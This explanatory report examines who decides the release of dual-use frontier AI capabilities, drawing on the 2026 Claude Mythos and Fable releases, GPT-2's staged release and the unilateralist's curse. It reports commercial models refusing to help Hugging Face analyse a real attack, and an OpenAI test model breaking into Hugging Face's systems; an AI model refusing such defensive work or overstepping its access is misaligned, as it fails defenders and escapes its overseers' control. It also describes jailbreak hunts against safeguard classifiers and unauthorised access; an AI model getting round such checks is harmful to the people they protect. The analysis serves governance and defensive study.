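# Who decides whether dual-use AI capabilities are released, and the case for an international framework

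## What is a release decision, and when is an AI capability dual-use?

A release decision is a choice about who may use an AI model or one of its capabilities, in what form, with which safeguards and from when. The company that trained the model usually decides, and for most models it does so mainly on commercial grounds. The decision becomes a matter of public safety when a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can help an attacker as readily as a defender. Two events in 2026 brought such decisions to wide attention. In April, the US company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to take two successor models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, offline worldwide. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks,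 while Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone for almost three weeks. Companies, governments and researchers now disagree about who should make such decisions and whether an international framework should govern them.

### Dual-use capabilities

A dual-use capability can be used for both protection and attack. The clearest example is finding flaws in software. Some programming mistakes let an outsider take control of the machine running the program. A flaw unknown to those who could fix it is called a zero-day vulnerability because they have had zero days to fix it. A defender who finds one reports it so that the maker can issue a fix, but an attacker who finds it first writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

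AI models now do both defensive and offensive security work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, mentions Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for zero-days and reportedly foiled a real attempt to exploit one in 2025. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The flaw was already public, so it was no longer a zero-day, but attackers can still use a public flaw on any machine that lacks the fix.

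Flaws of this kind matter most in shared infrastructure, meaning systems that many parties depend on and none controls alone, such as operating systems, open-source code libraries, payment networks and power grids. A hospital, a bank and a ministry may all run the same open-source library, maintained by a handful of volunteers. A flaw in the library then affects all three, and most users have to wait for the volunteers to repair it.

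An example from biology involves adeno-associated viruses, which can carry gene therapies into a patient's cells. A researcher who alters the genes of such a virus needs to know whether it will still assemble its outer shell. Anthropic tested whether its Mythos-class models could predict this for a set of unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Without training for the task, the models did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. How much it would help is harder to judge, since shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting and a harmful virus needs many other properties.

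In both fields, people trying to prevent harm and people trying to cause it can make the same request. A security engineer who wants a working exploit to test a fix will type much the same words as a thief. Developers therefore often can't tell from the text of a request whether answering it would do harm, so they end up asking who sent it, and much of how restricted release works follows from this.

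### Model, capability and safeguards

Calling a model "safe" or "dangerous" conflates the model itself, its capabilities and its safeguards. The model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A capability is something the model can do, and how well it can do it under given conditions. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using the model for harm. Some are in the weights, because developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and others are separate filters and monitoring that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

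A safeguard does not remove a capability from a model. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past safeguards, matter because they expose abilities the model still has. A developer who wants to remove the ability itself has to start earlier, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, though Bengio and colleagues warn that this may remove some useful abilities too.

Anthropic's launch of 9 June 2026, which offered one underlying model under two names, shows that the three can differ. Claude Fable 5 was available to any customer. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, the mass collection of a model's answers to train a competing model.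 When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told of the switch. More than 95% of early sessions involved no switch, so for most purposes the two products performed alike.

Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. A developer can evidently set different safeguards for each field and audience. In June, Anthropic released the model's general coding ability to everyone and its hacking ability to a few organisations, so it makes little sense to ask whether it "released" the model.

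The arrangement depends on the classifiers. In tests where nobody tried to evade them, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Outside testers then spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of request, and found none. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic considers complete prevention probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. The classifiers also redirect harmless requests, because Anthropic chose to send most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model so that it could launch sooner.

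Anthropic kept the split in the current versions, which it presented in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They again share one underlying model, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version.

### Four forms of release

Before most of these systems existed, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, placed the release options on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). On this scale, more open releases make outside scrutiny easier and control harder. Four broader forms are enough to describe the disputes of 2026.

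| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still see | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and systems | All use that it logs | Yes |
| Restricted access | Outside users whom the developer or a government has vetted | Each user's requests and the model's answers | Yes, user by user |
| General release with safeguards | Any customer | Requests and answers, but little of what customers do with them | Yes, with disruption for customers |
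| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Almost nothing | No |

Using a model internally is also a decision, though an easy one to overlook. Developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house for AI research, with limited outside oversight, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). One reason is that legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a system to outsiders, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Little is publicly known about how companies make their internal decisions, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack formal procedures for them. A closed model can also get out without anyone deciding to release it, if its weights are stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of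 no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Under both restricted access and general release, the model stays on servers that the developer controls or has contracted for, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Researchers call the controlled version "structured access". According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission. These controls can fail. Solaiman notes that approved users can share passwords or screens, and that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered a hosted version.

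A developer can partly choose how much it sees of how its models are used, but seeing more means less privacy for users. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' data, because some attacks are spread over many requests and do not show up in any single one.

Hosting also lets a developer repair safeguards after release, for every user at once. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak that prompted the US order in over 99% of cases, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). Even with a hosted model, a developer cannot recall what users have already taken from it. An exploit that a user wrote with the model still works after the developer closes the account, and a competitor can still train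 another model on answers it collected. "Yes" in the last column of the table means that the developer can stop further use.

Releasing a model's weights differs in kind from other forms of release, because anyone who downloads the file can copy it, change it and run it on their own machines. Sites that host models can delete the file, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. Users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. They may even do so by accident, because harmless training data can weaken safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI. If the developer releases a repaired version, it helps only those who choose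 to install it. Licence terms do not restore much control either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade.

The term "open source" is usually wrong for such models, since most developers publish the weights but not the training data or code. The weights alone bring large benefits. Researchers can examine the model directly, hospitals and firms can run it without sending sensitive data to anyone, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it. Tse and colleagues add that defenders responding to an attack can run such models on their own systems instead of depending on a few closed providers. In practice, the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced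 groups.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. When nobody is sure what a model can do, this is a reason to keep it closed at first. The reason is weaker when waiting also does harm, for instance to defenders who could have used the model in the meantime. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because one developer's release reaches every country and no country can reverse it.

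### Publishing methods and findings

A company can publish how it built a model while keeping the model itself closed. Solaiman separates access to the model from the components that let others replicate it, such as a paper on the training process, the training code and the configuration settings. Nobody can withdraw a method or weights once they are published. Using a published method still takes data, skill and computing power, which is a real barrier at the frontier, where leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The company also has to decide whether to publish what the model finds. A list of unrepaired security flaws would help attackers who have no access to the model, so security researchers normally withhold the details until a fix exists.

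### GPT-2, 2019

The first well-known attempt to slow a model's release for fear of misuse involved GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described a program with 1.5 billion weights that had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but held back the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

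Larger versions followed in stages, with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August. OpenAI used the pauses to watch for misuse, while four universities and research centres examined the models. It also watched its competitors. In May it judged that many others could already train a model as good as the one it was about to release, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

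OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November. Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of its texts, and it scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. That difference was too small to justify holding the full model back. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector recognised only about 95% of the model's texts, a rate the company thought too low to rely on. Still, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It conceded that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated people could replicate such models even if they were never released.

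It remains unclear whether the caution was warranted. The feared harm may not have appeared because others had time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was never good enough to cause it. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, had held the second view from the start. Each of the four stages also published model weights, which cannot be withdrawn the way a hosted model can. OpenAI could have stopped after any stage, as it said in August that it might, but it could not have withdrawn the weights it had already published.

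## What happened when companies decided alone?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared harms that nobody had yet seen. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it already had weeks of test results in which the model found and exploited flaws in widely used software. Because Anthropic released no weights, it could also give some users access and refuse others. The company was discussing the model with US officials at the time but made the decision itself.

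### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's simple test method. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment without internet access, and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, looked for possible flaws and ran the program to test them. If it found a flaw, it wrote a report with a working demonstration. The researchers ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different file, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

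One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver tells the sender which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each stretch was in the expected range, but not the start. An attacker could pick a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the machine treated the number as both too low and too high. It then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen further findings.

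Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. This comparison makes the new model look somewhat better than it is. According to Anthropic, almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, and the success rate fell from 72.4% to under 5% without them. The test setting also lacked some of the browser's normal defences.

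Anthropic had a commercial interest in impressive results, so outside tests carry more weight. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In AISI's tests of a later version of Mythos Preview, the model captured this network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had captured before, in 3 of 10.

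These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was watching for intruders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Who got access, and who did not

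Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction. They were most worried that it could combine several small footholds into a complete attack. Anthropic expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools had. It was less sure about the short run, because repairs take time, and it wanted defenders to have the model first. It also had no safeguards that could reliably block dangerous requests, and planned to try new ones on a weaker model.

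Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, in April (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the device maker Apple, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work, but in April it ran the programme itself.

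All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and most are large technology companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first 50 or so participants included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. There were also European banks without access, and the French developer Mistral AI responded by starting work on its own model. Anthropic also turned down a request from a member of a Chinese think tank.

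Financial authorities reacted quickly. Hours after the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in financial executives to warn them about the model, and several large US banks began testing it at the officials' request. The Bank of Canada met major lenders the next day. Later in April, India's finance minister and Japan's financial regulator held meetings on the threat. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access.

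On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. It chose organisations that met its security requirements and whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people through a few users, but it favours software makers over organisations that only run software. A hospital outside the programme benefits only after its suppliers fix their products and it installs the updates. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

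A handful of people in a private online forum also got around the restriction on the day of the announcement and kept using the model regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and one unnamed person. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they got in through a contractor's systems by guessing the model's web address. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. If the reports are right, the weak point was a contractor, and a better-equipped intruder could have looked for it too.

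### What the head start achieved

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

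Raw counts can mislead, though. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* reports that only 3 of the 271 Firefox flaws warranted CVEs, the public identifiers that let defenders track a flaw. The other 268 are not necessarily harmless, but the low number of CVEs suggests that the 271 flaws were not all separate ways to take over a computer. Outsiders also could not check most of the partners' findings, because Anthropic was withholding the details until fixes were widely in use.

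More is known about Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The public dashboard showed these totals in May, as given in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws the model reported | 23,019 |
| Flaws that reviewers confirmed | 1,726 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 97 |

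Finding real flaws was no longer the hard part. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 of these (90.6%) were real flaws and that 62.4% were high or critical.

After a flaw is found, people have to do most of the remaining work. Someone reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainer. The maintainer then has to design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a lot of poor bug reports written by other AI systems, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked Anthropic to send reports without checking them first, and it sent 1,129 of these. Users are protected only once they install the fix.

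By September little had changed. ThreatCluster's *Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability Discovery Bottleneck* reports that the security researcher Patrick Garrity counted over 26,000 findings, of which about 10% had reached the people responsible for the software and less than 1% had a fix. His total is close to the dashboard's, so it probably covers the open-source scan and leaves out most of what the partners found in their own products. His fix rate therefore shouldn't be applied to the partners' 10,000 flaws.

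The percentage also looks worse because it includes thousands of unchecked findings. Of the flaws that maintainers had heard about, about 6% were fixed by May and at most about 10% by September, which is still low. The usual deadline for publishing a flaw is 90 days after its discovery, so only the May figure came early in the process.

Companies that own their code fared better. Customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general release, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributed the difference largely to the fact that they were fixing their own software. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of fixes in one release. The head start therefore helped companies with engineers to spare much more than it helped the volunteer-run libraries that many of those companies depend on.

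Anthropic has tried to ease the problem by paying for help sorting reports and by encouraging partners to have the model write fixes. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports to open-source projects that sign up, without a human checking them first. Reports no longer wait for that check, but the maintainers' backlog may grow if they have to do the checking themselves.

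### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

Withholding a model protects people only if attackers have no good substitute. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, tested this shortly after the announcement. His best-known test, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, used a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. Fort isolated the faulty function, explained what it did and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including an open-weight model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

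However, Fort had not made the models search the rest of the code. They also had trouble recognising safe code. When he showed six of them the repaired function three times each, only one was right every time, and three reported a flaw in every run. A tool like that would give a maintainer too many false alarms. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one small model worked out the full attack, while another rated the code as robust.

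AISLE answered the first objection in *System Over Model*. Its software ran small models across the whole codebase and detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, without anyone selecting the code beforehand. AISLE gains commercially if customers believe the surrounding system matters more than the model, just as Anthropic gains if they believe the reverse. But the result suggests that withholding Mythos Preview could not keep such flaws hidden for long.

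The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, have less stake in how Mythos Preview is judged. They had already run several AI scanners on the library when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Results from one heavily checked library can't show how the model does on neglected code, but they do show that older models could find a lot.

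Epoch AI also looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations had made public. It was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI could not tell whether the rise came from a better model or from the money that Anthropic and others were suddenly spending on the search for flaws.

Its conclusion about exploits was firmer. It combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Fort's results are compatible with this. The small models he tested could reason about an attack on FreeBSD, but none came up with the idea of splitting the attack code, which was too long to fit through the flaw. Mythos Preview sent it in 15 pieces. Fort did not give the small models tools or let them experiment, so the gap may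 be smaller than it looked.

Anthropic's case for restricting the model still holds despite these doubts, but it is narrower. The model probably gave defenders only a modest advantage in finding flaws, with fewer false alarms, but it would have given attackers a larger advantage in exploiting them. This was fairly good news for defenders outside Glasswing, who could start searching for flaws with models already on sale.

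### OpenAI's access rules

OpenAI also restricts its specialised cyber models, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, but it first selected users by verifying their identity, whereas Anthropic first selected the organisations whose software mattered most. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI started in February 2026, individual security workers can apply by proving who they are, and companies can apply for whole teams. The most permissive models require further vetting. OpenAI's approach can reach independent researchers and small firms much sooner, but it also admits more people, and someone who passes an identity check may still intend harm.

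Meanwhile OpenAI had launched the ordinary GPT-5.5, which captured AISI's first network in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had in its first test. Sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe had followed. Epoch AI replied that many comparisons of the two models had used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both scored near the maximum. Still, one company's restriction could not stop a competitor from selling similar, if weaker, abilities.

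The two companies' rules have since moved closer together. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of cyber access to qualifying security professionals, who can apply for the tier that suits their work. It moved existing Glasswing members into a tier called Specialized Access.

### General release, and a pause

Anthropic quickly changed its mind about general release. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it launched Fable 5, with the classifiers that send cyber requests to a weaker model. Fortune noted that Anthropic had held such models back as too dangerous only two months earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic had presumably been testing the classifiers for some time, and diverting every request on a subject is easier than telling good requests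 from bad ones. But until the US government intervened three days after the launch, customers had only Anthropic's word that the new safeguards met the standard it had set in April.

By August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, though its staff used it heavily for coding and other work.

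Anthropic went further in November. On the 30th, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that screen for misuse. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

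The release pause is separate from the six-week training delay that made most of the headlines. Anthropic put off training its next-generation model until at least January to improve alignment and make the weights harder to steal. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. He had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not initially react badly to the delay.

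The pause on general release has no fixed length, and Anthropic will judge for itself when the classifiers are good enough. Outside evaluators now work inside the company with access much like an employee's, which should make a weak decision harder to hide. A competitor with a similar model is still free to release it in the meantime.

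## Should the safety of shared infrastructure depend on one company's decision?

Some critics think that the decision to release or withhold a model like Mythos should not belong to a company at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. When a company releases a dangerous capability, much of the harm falls on people who are neither its customers nor its owners.
2. Those people have no say in the decision, and often no warning.
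3. A careful choice by one company does not bind the next company with a similar model.
4. A public authority should therefore have power over the decision, and because shared infrastructure crosses borders, that authority should be international.

David Lie and Bruce Schneier, two computer-security experts, made much of this case in The Globe and Mail on 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Schneier reprinted the essay on his blog as *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Three days later Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, made a similar case to Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). Just Security, a law and policy website, published *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* later that month.

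The commentators cited here agree more on the problem than on the remedy. Lie and Schneier want globally coordinated rules on independent audits, publication of performance figures and funded access for researchers. A Just Security article calls for regulators who can test a model before deployment and pause its release. Bengio also wants a regulator, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and says the issue has to be handled internationally.

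### Who bears the harm

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. If a model helps criminals shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer, while the company that released the model may pay nothing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a company that maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release would earn $200 million in profit and cause $1 billion of expected damage. The company would withhold the model if it had to pay for all the damage, but would release it if it had to pay for only a tenth, because the $100 million it expected to pay would be less than its profit.

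Externalities can also make a company too cautious. Restricted access brings in subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent, while the company gains little from the protection that wider access would give others. Commey concludes that a company's ranking of its options is a poor guide to what is best for society, but he doesn't claim that companies usually err in one direction. An authority that could only block releases would not correct excessive caution.

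The timing of a release raises the same problem. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a company that chooses how long defenders can use a new AI system before attackers get it. The company cares about the defenders' losses as well as its own cost of delay. Even so, it chooses a shorter head start as delay becomes more expensive, and that head start can be shorter than society would want. Real companies probably care less about other people's losses than this one does.

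In a July 2026 incident that Commey also describes, one outside company suffered both kinds of harm. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model with reduced safeguards when the model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff then asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Hugging Face had not chosen OpenAI's test conditions or the other companies' safeguards.

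### People with no say

People have no say in most business decisions that affect them, and few would want a regulator to approve every one. Decisions about shared infrastructure are different mainly because the people affected can't protect themselves by going elsewhere. A patient doesn't know which code library the hospital's equipment depends on, and couldn't replace it anyway.

Lie and Schneier object that Anthropic, a company with limited staff, money and expertise, is choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure get defended first, though they do not accuse it of bad faith. When the company misses something in the software of a hospital or power grid, they write, the consequences fall on "people who never had a say".

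They also explain why it is likely to miss things. Language models work best on material that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and popular open-source projects. They work less well on industrial control systems, medical device software and regional banking systems, so giving access to the largest software makers does least for these systems. An attacker who knows one of them well could supply the knowledge the model lacks, and Anthropic's engineers might not think to look there. Lie and Schneier would give access to more academics and specialists, such as control-systems engineers. One of their readers objected that professors would share the model with their students. The reported break-in through a contractor makes that a reasonable worry, but outsiders could have more say without more of them getting access to the model.

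Bengio asked, "What about all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access?" The Bank of England had to press Anthropic to let British banks use the model. At the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, European regulators and executives said they had no access and did not fully understand what the model had found. Anthropic gave warning, and finance officials in several countries acted on it quickly. But Anthropic chose what to disclose and whom to brief, and another company might have said nothing.

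### The unilateralist's curse

Just Security describes the public in April as "relieved—rather than protected". Anthropic's choice looked reasonable, but the next developer could decide to sell the same abilities to everyone, or to publish the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with another model in January 2025.

Letting one company decide would be a problem even if every developer meant well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each take the same step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has only an imperfect estimate of the step's value. The step happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high. One of their examples is Thomas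 Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if released, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%. With ten developers and the same error rate, that chance rises to about 65%.

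In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, an agent's chance of misjudging a harmful release depends on how harmful it is. Each agent's estimate is the release's true value V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. If V is negative, an agent wrongly sees a positive value with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N agents does so with probability 1 − F(−V)^N. If the errors are normally distributed, an error rate of 10% means that V is about 1.3 standard deviations below zero, so the release is clearly harmful. If V is only half a standard deviation below zero, each agent errs 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five goes ahead rises to 84%. Mistakes are therefore most likely when the release is only slightly harmful and they do the least harm.

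Developers can make the opposite mistake of withholding a model that would have done more good than harm. The table assumes that five judges each have a 10% chance of error in either direction, and that their errors are independent.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that nobody makes a good release |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one of the five may release | 41% | 0.001% |
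| One judge decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

When any of five developers can release a model, one company's needless caution does little damage, because the other four would have to make the same mistake to keep the model from being released. It does more damage when only one company has the model. Anthropic was close to that position in April, so the unilateralist's curse was weak at first, and the risk of wrongly releasing or wrongly withholding the model was simply Anthropic's own chance of error. The curse grew as competitors caught up. If everyone has to agree to a release, one mistaken judge can block a good one. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and compare it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

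In practice, developers are unlikely to make errors independently, because they use similar tests, read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all five always made the same mistakes, every figure in the table would be 10%. If they relied on one shared judgment half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance that at least one made a harmful release would be about 25%. Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make group decisions less effective as a remedy, because a committee of people who think alike is no better than any one of its members. A public authority would add most if its tests and staff differed from the companies'.

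The model leaves out commercial pressure. A company that stands to gain from a release may judge it too favorably, which makes error more likely than honest uncertainty alone would. The model also treats a release as one event, although a developer can stop further use of a hosted AI model. Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is milder when people can undo the action, so it matters most for open-weight releases.

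### Can developers avoid the curse without an authority?

A developer who knows about the unilateralist's curse can, in principle, correct for it by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour and demanding a larger margin of safety. Bostrom and colleagues calculated this margin for a simple case in which the typical error is one unit. With two agents, each should act only if it estimates the value of acting at 0.54 or more. With four, the threshold rises to 1. But a company that demands a larger margin may lose customers to one that doesn't.

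Members of a profession have sometimes agreed to limit their work without a law requiring it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped their experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines. AI developers could do something similar, though they have more money at stake than the microbiologists had.

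The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* complains that people invoke the curse to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues take this kind of objection seriously, since much progress came from people who ignored the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret US documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. They answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the relevant group may include everyone affected, who might have voted for the leak. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that better coordination can also strengthen groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel.

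GPT-2 gives the objection some support. Several groups replicated the model while OpenAI held it back, and OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse. For a capability like that, it helped that no single body could keep it from everyone.

### Do companies know best?

A company knows its own model better than any official does, and government testers are short of staff and money. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, had a budget of under $10 million. He added that the White House had just dismissed the center's new director for having worked at Anthropic.

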